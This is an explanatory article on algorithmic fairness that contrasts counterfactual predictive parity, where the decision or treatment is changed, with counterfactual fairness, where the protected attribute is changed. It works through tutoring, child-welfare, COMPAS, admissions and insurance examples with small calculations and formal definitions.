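# Counterfactual predictive parity compared with counterfactual fairness

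## What does a reader need to know about predictions, decisions and counterfactuals?

Counterfactual predictive parity and counterfactual fairness are two tests of whether a classifier, a rule that sorts people into categories, works fairly across groups such as races or sexes. Auditors may call either one a counterfactual test, but the same classifier can pass one and fail the other. An auditor testing for counterfactual predictive parity imagines changing a decision somebody made about a person, such as giving a student a tutor, while an auditor testing for counterfactual fairness imagines changing the person's race, sex or other protected attribute.

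### The order of events

Both tests can be described using one timeline. It starts with the protected attribute (A), the characteristic across which the auditor judges fairness. Next come the features (X), the recorded facts about a person, many of which the attribute may have influenced. A classifier uses the features to make a prediction (Ŷ). Someone then makes a decision (D), often using the prediction, and an outcome (Y) is observed later.

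For example, *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) uses data from more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The features describe the allegation and the county's records on everyone involved. The prediction is an estimate of risk, the decision is whether to open an investigation, and the outcome is whether the case comes back to the hotline within six months.

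The usual mathematical set-up of classification leaves out the decision D. It assumes that nothing anyone does on the basis of the features can influence the outcome, as the textbook chapter *Classification* points out. The assumption fails when a school predicts that a student will drop out and then steps in to help. It also fails when a hotline investigates a family, which makes a second call less likely.

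### From score to flag

Most classifiers work in two stages. A formula gives each person a score for risk or merit, and whoever runs the system then picks a threshold. People on the risky side of the threshold get a flag (Ŷ = 1) and the rest do not (Ŷ = 0). The formula may come from a statistical model fitted to past cases, or it may be something much simpler, such as the body mass index. A doctor who treats everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes has built a classifier from that score.

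A high score can mean either low or high risk. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, notes that a high credit score usually means a low risk of default, so a lender flags people below a threshold, while a life insurer that scores the probability of death flags people above one. In one of Charpentier's illustrations, where a high score means high risk, a threshold of 60% correctly flags about 66% of the people who go on to have the bad outcome (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags about 10% of those who do not (the false positive rate). Lowering the threshold would flag more people in both groups.

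### Predictive parity and two rival criteria

Suppose a school flags students it expects to fail an exam. There are two groups of 100 students, and for now nobody gets help, so no decision affects the outcome.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and failed | 40 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged and failed | 10 | 16 |
| All who failed | 50 | 32 |

Predictive parity holds when, among people given the same prediction, the observed outcome is equally common in every group. It holds here because 80% of flagged students fail in both groups (40 of 50 and 16 of 20), as do 20% of unflagged students (10 of 50 and 16 of 80). A teacher can therefore interpret a flag the same way for students in either group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) states a weaker version of the condition that covers only flagged people.

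Demographic parity requires the school to flag every group at the same rate. The school doesn't meet this requirement, because it flags 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires that people with the same outcome have the same chance of a flag in every group. The school doesn't meet this requirement either. Among students who failed, it had flagged 80% in group 0 and 50% in group 1. Among students who passed, it had flagged 20% in group 0 and about 6% in group 1.

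The trouble comes from the base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome: 50% in group 0 and 32% in group 1. Chouldechova derived an identity that ties the quantities together within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the share of people with the outcome whom the classifier does not flag. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the right-hand side differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives two exceptions: equal base rates, or an algorithm that never flags anyone wrongly. If the condition also applies to unflagged people, the second exception is limited to perfect prediction.

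Demographic parity conflicts with both of the other criteria. A group's base rate is the average of the failure rates among its flagged and unflagged members, weighted by the size of each set. If two groups match on both failure rates and on the share flagged, their base rates must also match. The share flagged is itself an average of the true and false positive rates, weighted by the base rate. Two groups with equal error rates but unequal base rates can therefore be flagged at the same rate only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, in which case a flag carries no information about the outcome. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) collects these results. When base rates are unequal, the three criteria generally cannot all hold, so an auditor has to choose among them.

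### What a counterfactual is

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. If a student passed an exam with a tutor's help, "she would have failed without a tutor" is a counterfactual. No exam record can confirm it, because the record shows only what did happen.

Comparing tutored students with untutored ones doesn't help much either. Teachers assign tutors to the students they worry about, so tutored students may fail more often than the others even if every session helps. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) make the same point in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* about medicine, where doctors treat the patients they believe to be at high risk. Statisticians and computer scientists have two formal languages for dealing with this problem.

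**Potential outcomes.** In this language each person has two outcomes from the start. Y⁰ is what would happen without the treatment and Y¹ is what would happen with it. The decision selects which of them becomes visible:

Y = D × Y¹ + (1 − D) × Y⁰

The data contain Y¹ for a tutored student (D = 1) and Y⁰ for an untutored one. The other value is always missing, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Adding more students does not solve this, because each of them is also missing one value. An analyst can still estimate averages of Y⁰ over a group, under assumptions about how people came to be treated.

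Coston and colleagues use a classroom example to show why the missing value matters for fairness. A model predicts perfectly who will fail without a tutor. Every tutored student passes, but the sessions clash with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. The records then show some boys who were flagged but passed, which makes the model's false positive rate look higher for boys than for girls. The model predicted everyone's Y⁰ correctly, so the apparent unfairness comes entirely from the tutoring.

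**Structural causal models.** The second language consists of equations. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining a causal model as a set of observable variables, a set of unobserved background factors (U), and one equation per observable variable that gives its value from its causes and U. To intervene on a variable, the analyst replaces its equation with a fixed value.

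An invented example shows the procedure. Let X be the hours of help with schoolwork that a student gets at home each week, let A be 1 for girls and 0 for boys, and suppose that

X = 4 − 2A + U

For a girl who gets 2 hours, the analyst first solves 2 = 4 − 2 + U to find her background factor, U = 0. The analyst then sets A to 0 and recomputes X with the same U, which gives 4 hours. Pearl calls these three steps abduction, action and prediction. If the school flags everyone with fewer than 3 hours, it flags this girl but would not have flagged her had she been a boy. Changing only "girl" to "boy" in her file would have left X at 2 and the flag in place.

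The answer depends on the equation. If the gap between girls and boys had been half an hour instead of two hours, the same girl would have had U = −1.5, her counterfactual hours would have been 2.5, and she would still have been flagged. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the equations is a strong assumption. In realistic models, the evidence also rarely determines U exactly, so the first step gives a range of possible values, each with a probability.

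### Two places to intervene

An analyst can intervene on the decision D or the attribute A, and either change affects only what comes later on the timeline. Changing D alters only the outcome, because A, the features X and the prediction Ŷ all come before the decision. Since A comes first, changing it can alter X, Ŷ, D and the outcome.

Counterfactual predictive parity is predictive parity with the observed outcome replaced by the potential outcome under one stated decision, such as not assigning a tutor. Counterfactual fairness holds when a person's prediction would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different.

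Coston and colleagues describe a student for whom the two kinds of counterfactual lead to different judgments. She is at high risk of failing because her parents or earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Suppose the school's model flags her and she would fail without a tutor. Two auditors could agree on every fact about her and still judge the flag differently. One imagines a different decision and counts the flag as correct, while the other imagines a different sex, finds that the model would not have flagged her, and counts the flag as a violation.

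Papers on decisions tend to use potential outcomes, and Kusner and colleagues use structural equations, but either notation can express a change to the decision or a change to the attribute. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, write the decision a person would have received under another value of the attribute much as a medical statistician writes the outcome under another drug. The attribute is then the treatment, and the decision is the outcome. A reader who sees the word "counterfactual" in an audit therefore has to check which variable the auditor changed.

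### Audits and the law

A fairness audit checks a system's predictions or decisions against a stated criterion. Journalists, a developer and an academic all carried out audits in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used data from public records requests to report that, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Among those who were rearrested, black defendants were only about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk label. Comparing both error rates in this way amounts to a test of equalized odds. The developer, Northpointe, tested predictive parity instead, and replied that people with a high-risk label were rearrested at about the same rate whatever their race. Chouldechova reanalysed 6,150 defendants from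 the same data and found reoffending rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. She showed that with such a gap, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

The fairness tests in that dispute did not need counterfactuals. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious because they require only each person's group, prediction and outcome, which is often all the data an outsider can get. They also prove that no oblivious test can distinguish between two systems that produce identical statistics from different causal structures, even if one structure looks fair and the other doesn't. Both kinds of counterfactual audit are meant to overcome this limit by adding causal assumptions, though about different parts of the timeline.

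Two doctrines in US law bear on such audits. Disparate treatment is the use of a protected attribute in a decision. According to *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), one way to prove it is to show that a similarly situated person outside the protected class "would not have suffered the same fate". Disparate impact, as Mishler and colleagues summarise it, covers practices that have an unjustifiable adverse effect on people who share a protected characteristic, regardless of intent. Machine-learning papers sometimes use "disparate impact" more loosely to mean a failure of demographic parity, but unequal rates alone do not show that a practice lacks justification. Federal enforcement of disparate impact narrowed in 2026. The Justice Department found that the employment commission's guidelines violated civil rights law, as CBS News reported in *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*. The Education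 Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

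## What does counterfactual predictive parity require?

Ordinary predictive parity compares predictions with observed outcomes, which depend partly on who got help. This makes it misleading for tools that guide an intervention, so Coston and colleagues proposed counterfactual predictive parity. Developers usually train and test these tools on past records as if the only task were to forecast, so the tools estimate how likely a bad outcome is under past decisions. But a hotline worker deciding whether to investigate a family needs to know the chance of a second call if nobody investigates.

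The two numbers differ most where investigations work best. A family that did well after an investigation is recorded as a good outcome, so a tool trained on those records learns to give similar families low scores. A worker who relied on the scores would stop investigating the families who benefit most from investigation. *From algorithms to action* describes the same problem in cancer care, where the usual models predict a patient's outcome by assuming that doctors will keep treating patients as they always have. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that designers treat automated decision systems as prediction problems, although in use the systems are policy interventions.

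This becomes a fairness problem when groups differ in how much treatment they got or in how well it worked. If doctors routinely give one subgroup an effective treatment, a sound model will seem to overestimate that subgroup's risk, as *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) points out.

The treatment can be a different decision from the one the tool guides. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe a bank that approves loans with one model and sets interest rates with an older one. A high rate makes a loan harder to repay, so charging one group more would create a gap in repayment between groups, and a new approval model would learn that gap from the data. Fawkes and colleagues looked for policies of this kind behind 14 fairness benchmark datasets and judged that 85% had the problem.

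### Two classrooms

Coston and colleagues illustrate the fairness problem using the example of two neighbouring classrooms that use the same perfect model. In the first, sports practice keeps the girls away from tutoring.

Suppose the records cover 20 boys and 20 girls. The model flags 10 of each, and 5 of the flagged boys get a tutor. Those 5 pass, as do the 10 boys who weren't flagged, and the other flagged students fail. The model flagged 5 of the 15 boys who pass, so the false positive rate for boys is 33%. The rate for girls is zero.

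The second classroom holds its sessions at lunch, so girls can attend too, and the teachers assign the tutor at random. They don't know that this tutor is only good at preparing boys. If 5 flagged boys and 5 flagged girls get help, the boys pass and the girls fail. The exam results are the same as in the first classroom, although the teachers gave both sexes an equal chance of a tutor.

Coston and colleagues use both examples to discuss false positive rates, but the tutoring distorts predictive value just as much. In either classroom, 5 of the 10 flagged boys fail (50%), compared with all 10 flagged girls (100%). An auditor testing ordinary predictive parity would conclude that a flag is half as reliable for boys as for girls. If the school responded by flagging fewer boys, it would remove flags from boys who would fail without a tutor.

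### The definition

Counterfactual predictive parity removes the effect of tutoring by asking about Y⁰, the outcome without treatment:

Y⁰ ⊥ A | Ŷ

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same". For a yes-or-no prediction the condition has two parts:

P(Y⁰ = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

P(Y⁰ = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = 0) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = 1)

The first line requires that, among flagged students, the same share of boys and girls would fail without a tutor. The second requires the same among unflagged students. The share can differ between flagged and unflagged students, and it should if the flag has any predictive value.

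The model in the two classrooms satisfies counterfactual predictive parity because, without a tutor, every flagged student would fail and every unflagged student would pass, whatever their sex. A perfect predictor of Y⁰ always satisfies the criterion, but an imperfect one can too. For example, the model would still satisfy it if 80% of flagged students and 20% of unflagged students in each group would fail without a tutor.

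Other criteria have counterfactual versions too. Mishler and colleagues give the general recipe, which is to take a criterion that mentions the observed outcome and put the relevant potential outcome in its place. Equalized odds becomes counterfactual equalized odds:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y⁰

Counterfactual predictive parity requires that, among flagged students, boys and girls would be equally likely to fail without a tutor, and likewise among students who aren't flagged. Counterfactual equalized odds instead groups students by whether they would fail without a tutor, and requires that boys and girls in each group be equally likely to be flagged.

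Predictive parity and equalized odds still conflict after the substitution, because Chouldechova's identity holds for any yes-or-no outcome, including Y⁰. If the groups have different untreated base rates, meaning different shares who would have the outcome if nobody got treatment, an imperfect classifier generally can't satisfy both counterfactual criteria. The substitution can, however, create or remove a gap in base rates. In the classrooms, 25% of boys and 50% of girls fail the exam, but without tutoring half of each group would have failed, so tutoring created the whole difference.

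### Choosing the baseline

The definition needs a baseline, the decision under which the analyst wants to know the risk. Coston and colleagues note that most settings have a natural one, usually to do nothing: the school offers no support, or the hotline opens no investigation. For a defendant awaiting trial, Mishler and colleagues take it to be release. They also explain that a baseline of no investigation suits child welfare because call screeners must send a case for investigation whenever a child is in apparent danger, regardless of how likely the investigation is to help. Screeners therefore need a tool that estimates the risk without an investigation.

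Some decisions need a baseline other than doing nothing. A lender, for example, wants to know whether an applicant would repay if the bank granted the loan. Services that want to help the people who would respond best, rather than those at highest risk, need to compare Y¹ with Y⁰. Coston and colleagues designed their measures mainly for services that put the riskiest cases first.

Whether counterfactual predictive parity holds can depend on the baseline decision. In the second classroom, suppose the auditor asks what would happen if every student had the tutor. None of the flagged boys would fail, but all of the flagged girls would. The same flags satisfy parity for Y⁰ but not for Y¹, so an auditor who reports that parity holds has to say under which decision.

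The baseline also limits the choice of outcome. Earlier work on the Allegheny County hotline tried to predict whether the county would place a child outside the home. Coston and colleagues couldn't use that outcome because placements appear in the data only for families under investigation, so the data can't be used to estimate the risk of placement without an investigation. They predicted repeat calls to the hotline instead.

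### How treatment separates the two tests

A short calculation shows when the ordinary and counterfactual tests disagree. Take the people in one group who have the same prediction. The ones who have the observed outcome are either untreated people with Y⁰ = 1 or treated people with Y¹ = 1:

observed rate = P(D = 0, Y⁰ = 1) + P(D = 1, Y¹ = 1)

The second term covers the students who fail despite having a tutor. To find the rate if nobody had a tutor, the analyst keeps the first term and replaces the second with the treated people who would have failed without help:

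untreated rate = P(D = 0, Y⁰ = 1) + P(D = 1, Y⁰ = 1)

Subtracting one from the other leaves the net reduction, the share of these people whom treatment saved from the outcome, minus any whom it harmed:

untreated rate − observed rate = P(D = 1, Y⁰ = 1) − P(D = 1, Y¹ = 1)

Two groups with the same observed rate have the same untreated rate only if treatment reduced the rate by the same number of percentage points in both. The net reduction can't exceed the share of people treated. If a school tutored 5% of its flagged students, the observed and untreated rates for all flagged students differ by at most 5 points.

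A model can pass the ordinary test and fail the counterfactual one. In the original school example, each group had 100 students, 80% of the flagged students in each group failed, and nobody got help. Suppose instead that teachers had tutored four flagged students in group 1 who would otherwise have failed.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and tutored | 0 | 4 |
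| Flagged and failed | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged and would fail without a tutor | 40 | 20 |
| Observed failure rate | 80% | 80% |
| Failure rate without tutoring | 80% | 100% |

Predictive parity still holds in the records. But without help, a flagged student in group 1 is certain to fail, while a flagged student in group 0 has an 80% chance of failing. A teacher who treated the two flags as equivalent when assigning tutors would underestimate the need in group 1.

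### Theorem 2 and its conditions

Coston and colleagues' Theorem 2 formalizes this reasoning. It assumes that a classifier satisfies ordinary predictive parity and that some people went untreated in every combination of group, prediction and value of Y⁰. Without the second assumption, the records might not show a group's need at all. If teachers had tutored every girl who would otherwise fail, and those girls all passed, the girls' observed failure rate would be zero no matter how many had needed help.

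Under these assumptions, counterfactual predictive parity holds if and only if a balance condition holds for every group a, prediction ŷ and outcome value y:

P(D = 1, Y¹ = y | ŷ) − P(D = 1, Y¹ = y | ŷ, a) = P(Y⁰ = y | ŷ) × [P(D = 1 | Y⁰ = y, ŷ) − P(D = 1 | Y⁰ = y, ŷ, a)]

If y is failure, the left side compares the share of students in one group who had a tutor and still failed with the share among everyone who has the same prediction. The right side makes the same comparison for how often students who would fail without a tutor get one. If these students get tutors more often in one group than average, that group must also have correspondingly more students who fail despite tutoring. For a classifier that satisfies ordinary predictive parity, this amounts to the rule derived above, that the net reduction must be equal in every group.

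The balance condition can hold by coincidence. For example, a model might flag 100 boys and 100 girls, all of whom would fail without a tutor. Teachers tutor 20 of the boys, who all pass, and 40 of the girls, half of whom pass. Eighty boys and eighty girls fail, so both kinds of parity hold, although teachers tutored twice as many girls and the tutoring worked half as well for them.

Coston and colleagues also give stronger conditions that guarantee balance without relying on coincidence:

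D ⊥ A | Y⁰, Ŷ

(Y¹, D) ⊥ A | Ŷ

The first condition requires teachers to tutor boys and girls at the same rate if they have the same prediction and would do equally well without a tutor. The second requires that, once the prediction is known, a student's sex gives no further information about whether the student gets a tutor or how the student would do with one. Both conditions fail in the classroom where only boys can attend. In the classroom with the lunchtime sessions, the first holds because the teachers assign the tutor at random, but the second fails because the tutor helps only boys.

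Coston and colleagues doubt that many real settings meet these conditions. Developers train a classifier to predict the outcome, so there is little reason to expect its predictions to account for all the influence of race or sex on who gets treatment. They cite research suggesting that in child welfare and criminal justice, people of some races are more likely to face intervention than others with the same true risk. Treatment would also have to work equally well for people in different groups who have the same prediction. If either requirement fails, parity in Y⁰ depends on a cancellation like the one between the boys and girls above, which Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect.

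The theorem is algebra, so it holds even if the records leave out some of the reasons why people got treatment. Checking it against real data is harder, because an auditor must estimate the missing values of Y⁰. The claim that the conditions rarely hold is a judgement about typical settings. It concerns exact equality, which few real datasets would show on any measure, so the size of the gap matters more for an audit.

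Mishler and colleagues simulated how such a gap grows, using equalized odds rather than predictive parity. In their simulated school district, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. Tutors are given to 60% of those minority students and 40% of those majority students. The classifier satisfies ordinary equalized odds. If tutoring has no effect, it also identifies the same share of the students who would fail without a tutor in both groups. As tutoring becomes more effective, the classifier's detection rate for minority students falls further below its rate for majority students.

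### When the two tests agree

If the decision can't affect the outcome, Y⁰ and Y¹ both equal the observed outcome. The net reduction is then zero in every group, and counterfactual predictive parity is the same as predictive parity. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) uses diabetes screening as an example. A blood test reveals whether a patient has diabetes but doesn't affect whether they have it, so an auditor can work with observed outcomes. The paper contrasts this with college admissions, where being admitted may well change whether an applicant earns a degree.

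Whether the two tests agree depends on how the auditor defines the outcome. If the outcome were complications from diabetes five years later, the screening decision would affect it, because an early diagnosis gives patients time to change their diet and exercise habits. The two tests also agree if nobody in the data got the treatment, for instance if a school collected its exam records before it hired any tutors.

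### A second definition with the same name

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, credit counterfactual predictive parity to Coston and colleagues but write it differently:

Y¹ ⊥ A | D = 0

In their example, a college admits (D = 1) or rejects (D = 0) applicants, and the outcome is a degree from any institution. The condition requires that, among rejected applicants, the share who would have earned a degree if admitted be the same in every race group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also use this version. Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, describe the criterion as one about counterfactuals of the outcome with respect to an earlier treatment decision, which fits both versions. A reader who knows only the name or that description can't tell which version an author means.

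The most important difference is that Coston and colleagues group people by prediction, while Nilforoshan and colleagues group them by decision. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that the literature is sometimes ambiguous between the two, and they leave predictions out of their definitions. The distinction matters when a person can overrule the tool. Suppose a school flags 10 students in each of two groups, and 8 of the 10 in each would fail without a tutor. Teachers tutor all 10 in group 0 but have time for only 5 in group 1, and they pick 5 who would all fail without a tutor. The share who would fail without a tutor is 80% among flagged students in both groups, but among tutored students it is 80% in group 0 and 100% in group 1.

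Coston and colleagues also require parity both among flagged people and among unflagged people. Nilforoshan and colleagues require it only among people who got a negative decision, and they call this condition the least demanding of the causal criteria they study. A college can meet this condition even if 90% of the students it admits from one group graduate and only 60% of those it admits from another.

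Finally, the papers use different potential outcomes. Coston and colleagues use the outcome without the intervention, while Nilforoshan and colleagues use the outcome with admission. Fawkes and colleagues combine parts of both, grouping people by prediction but using the outcome under D = 1.

| Version | People compared across groups | Rate that must be equal |
|---|---|---|
| Coston and colleagues | Flagged people; unflagged people | Outcome if untreated (Y⁰) |
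| Fawkes and colleagues | Flagged people; unflagged people | Outcome if D = 1 (Y¹) |
| Nilforoshan and colleagues | People with D = 0 | Outcome if D = 1 (Y¹) |

Much of the difference in potential outcomes between the two definitions is a matter of labelling. An analyst could equally call rejection the treatment and admission the baseline. The outcome after admission is then Y⁰, the rejected applicants are those with D = 1, and the admissions condition becomes Y⁰ ⊥ A | D = 1. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this condition as a variant of their definition. If the college also rejects exactly those applicants whom a classifier flags as unlikely to graduate, then D and Ŷ are identical, and the condition is the half of Coston and colleagues' definition that covers flagged applicants. Relabelling can't supply the half that covers unflagged applicants, or make decisions match predictions where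 people use their own judgement.

Grouping by decision also makes the criterion harder to check. Rejected applicants have no observed outcome under admission, so the auditor has to estimate it for all of them. But when people are grouped by whether a tool flags them, some of those flagged may have gone untreated, and their Y⁰ is in the records.

There may be no decision policy that meets Nilforoshan and colleagues' condition. In their extreme example, a college has no places and rejects everyone, so the condition fails whenever the groups differ in the share of their members who would graduate if admitted. A college with few places has the same problem. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, 70 in group 0 and 40 in group 1 would graduate if admitted, and the college has 10 places. Even if the college knew exactly who would graduate and gave every place to future graduates from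 group 0, 60 of that group's 90 rejected applicants (67%) would have graduated. If it instead gave every place to people in group 1 who would not graduate, 40 of that group's 90 rejected applicants (44%) would have graduated. The two rates can't be equal, because 67% is the lowest possible rate for group 0 and 44% is the highest for group 1.

With 50 places, the college could satisfy the condition by, for example, giving them all to future graduates from group 0. Of the 50 people it rejected from that group, 20 would have graduated. That is 40%, the same as in group 1, where it rejected everyone. A lottery would meet counterfactual equalized odds, because everyone has the same chance of a place, but it wouldn't satisfy counterfactual predictive parity. The rejected applicants would be a random sample of each group, so about 70% of them in group 0 and 40% in group 1 would have graduated.

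## What do criteria based on changing the protected attribute require?

Counterfactual fairness changes the protected attribute and leaves the decision D out altogether. To state the criterion of Kusner and colleagues exactly, let Ŷ(a) be the prediction a person would get if the attribute were set to a and the person's background factors U stayed as they are. The criterion is

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

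for every prediction y, every combination of features x and group a, and every other value a′ of the attribute. Both sides describe people who have features x and belong to group a. The left side covers the predictions they get now, and the right side covers the predictions they would have got in group a′. The formula compares probabilities because several values of U may fit the same record.

The formula also omits the observed outcome, so the criterion doesn't require predictions to be accurate. For example, an insurer that charged every driver the same price would satisfy it.

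### The three steps on one model

Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. These equations put invented numbers on the example:

X = 2A + U

Y = 10 + 3U

Here A is 1 for the group that favours red cars and 0 for the other group, which is the same size. X is a score for how red the car is, and Y is the driver's yearly accident cost in hundreds of dollars. U is the driver's aggressiveness, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups.

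Suppose the insurer ignores race and predicts cost from colour alone. Linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits past records, gives

Ŷ = 10 + 1.5(X − 1)

A driver in group 1 whose car scores 3 gets a prediction of 13, or $1,300. The three steps test whether that is counterfactually fair:

1. Infer the background factor. Since 3 = 2 + U, her aggressiveness is U = 1.
2. Change the attribute from A = 1 to A = 0.
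3. Recompute everything that depends on it. Her car would score 0 + 1 = 1, and her prediction would be 10, or $1,000.

She would be exactly as aggressive in the other group, and the insurer would charge her $300 less. The predictor fails.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The insurer in this example followed fairness through unawareness, the rule of keeping the protected attribute out of the inputs. The rule doesn't help here because the car's colour carries information about race. Any price that rises with redness fails the test, since changing A always changes X.

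Adding race to the regression solves the problem. The best-fitting line is then

Ŷ = 10 + 3X − 6A

Replacing X with 2A + U turns this into 10 + 3U, so race cancels out. The driver's prediction is $1,300 both in her own group and in the other. The insurer has to know her race to correct for its effect on the colour of her car.

An auditor who edited only the race field in her file would reach the wrong verdict on both predictors. The colour-only prediction would look fair because it wouldn't change, while the corrected prediction would look unfair because it would rise from $1,300 to $1,900. Kusner and colleagues explain that such an edit compares two different people. A driver in group 0 with a car that scores 3 has an aggressiveness of 3, while the driver in group 1 has an aggressiveness of 1.

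Including the attribute doesn't always work, however. Suppose that repair shops overcharge members of group 1 by $200 a year, so that

Y = 10 + 3U + 2A

A regression on colour and race now gives Ŷ = 10 + 3X − 4A, which predicts every driver's cost exactly. It predicts $1,500 for our driver, and would have predicted $1,300 if the driver had been in the other group. A perfect predictor of the outcome therefore fails counterfactual fairness whenever the attribute affects the outcome. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that if people are worse off because of something outside their control, a fair predictor should predict only the part of the outcome that the attribute doesn't cause.

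### Predictors built from unaffected variables

A predictor is guaranteed to be counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect, directly or through other variables. The second step changes A and the third recomputes whatever depends on A, so if none of the inputs depend on A, the prediction can't change. A predictor can also be counterfactually fair without meeting this condition. The corrected insurance predictor uses colour, which race does affect, and still passes, but only because two effects cancel. They would not cancel if the true coefficient on race were 1 instead of 2.

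The guarantee has an odd gap, because a predictor could freely use the mother's race, which affects her child's race but isn't affected by it. Kusner and colleagues say the problem is with the list of protected attributes, which should include the mother's race, rather than with the definition.

In practice, race and sex may affect nearly every recorded feature, which leaves few for a predictor to use. Kusner and colleagues therefore set out three levels of assumption. The first uses only recorded features that the attribute doesn't affect. The second adds unobserved variables, which the analyst estimates from the recorded data. At the third, the analyst assumes complete equations for the features, so the part of each feature that the attribute doesn't explain can serve as an input.

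They tried the second and third levels on survey data about 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from college grades and entrance exam scores. They ruled out the first level because they believed race and sex influenced both predictors. At the second level, they assumed that a student's unobserved knowledge affects all the grades and scores. At the third, they predicted each student's college grades and exam score from race and sex, subtracted these predictions from the actual values, and used the differences to predict first-year grades.

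| Predictor | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| All features, with race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Third level (remainders) | 0.918 |
| Second level (estimated knowledge) | 0.929 |

The loss of accuracy is small but hard to interpret, because Kusner and colleagues measured error against first-year grades, which they believed race and sex had also influenced. Removing that influence makes a predictor look less accurate.

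Kusner and colleagues then generated artificial students from their second-level model and changed the students' race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both ordinary predictors, though less for the one that did not use race and sex. Changing sex shifted them little, because sex had almost no effect on grades or scores in the fitted model. All of these results depend on that model being right, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data.

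### Individuals, records and averages

Mitchell and colleagues arrange criteria of this kind from strongest to weakest. They write them for decisions, but the same forms apply to predictions:

| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Individual | Ŷ(a) = Ŷ(a′) for every person |
| Conditional | The averages of Ŷ(a) and Ŷ(a′) match among people with the same data |
| Population | The averages of Ŷ(a) and Ŷ(a′) match across everyone |

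They call the last one counterfactual parity, a name easily confused with counterfactual predictive parity. This criterion is much weaker than the first. Suppose that if all of a school's students were girls, the school would flag ten students it doesn't flag now and stop flagging ten others. The average wouldn't change, so counterfactual parity holds, although sex decides the flag for 20 students. Kusner and colleagues reject average criteria because half of the population could face strong discrimination while the other half benefits from it.

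Mitchell and colleagues place Kusner and colleagues' criterion in the middle row. The type of prediction determines how much weaker that row is than the first. Two women with identical records might both score 60, but if they had been men, one would have scored 50 and the other 70 because their background factors differ. The average would still be 60, so the conditional version in the table holds, but the individual version fails because each woman's score would change. Kusner and colleagues' formula would also fail, since it compares the full distribution of scores. For a yes-or-no flag calculated from the record, the conditional and individual versions are equivalent. Everyone with the same record gets the same flag, so the average can stay the same only if nobody's flag would change.

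### Allowing some routes

All the versions so far count every way in which the attribute can affect a prediction. Sometimes that seems too strict. In the 1970s the graduate school at Berkeley accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments the gap vanished, and some departments accepted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. A causal graph of an admissions score might have two routes:

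sex → department → score

sex → score

Path-specific fairness requires the effect to be zero only along routes that someone has judged unfair. To separate the routes, the analyst changes the attribute for one and keeps its real value for the other. Take an invented score, where A is 1 for women and M is 1 for a competitive department:

Ŷ = 50 − 10M − 5A

Suppose a woman who applied to a competitive department scores 35, and that as a man she would have chosen a less competitive one. Changing her sex and letting her department change with it gives a score of 50, so the total effect is 15 points. Changing her sex but keeping her department gives 40, so the direct effect is 5 points and the effect through the department is the other 10.

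If the university deletes the last term and uses Ŷ = 50 − 10M, she scores 40 whether she is a woman or a man, as long as her department stays fixed. The score then satisfies path-specific fairness with the department route allowed. It still fails counterfactual fairness, because as a man she would have applied to a different department and scored 50. Kusner and colleagues, who propose a path-dependent version of their own criterion, argue that the department route can be allowed because applicants control their choice of department, but no admissions data could establish whether that makes the route fair.

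A predictor that passes can also fail once a route is allowed. The corrected insurance predictor, 10 + 3X − 6A, satisfies counterfactual fairness because the effect of A through colour (+6) cancels its direct effect (−6). If the insurer declared the colour route acceptable, only the direct effect of −6 would count, and the predictor would fail.

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reduces most of these criteria to two choices: which routes count, and which facts the analyst conditions on to pick out the people to whom the comparison applies.

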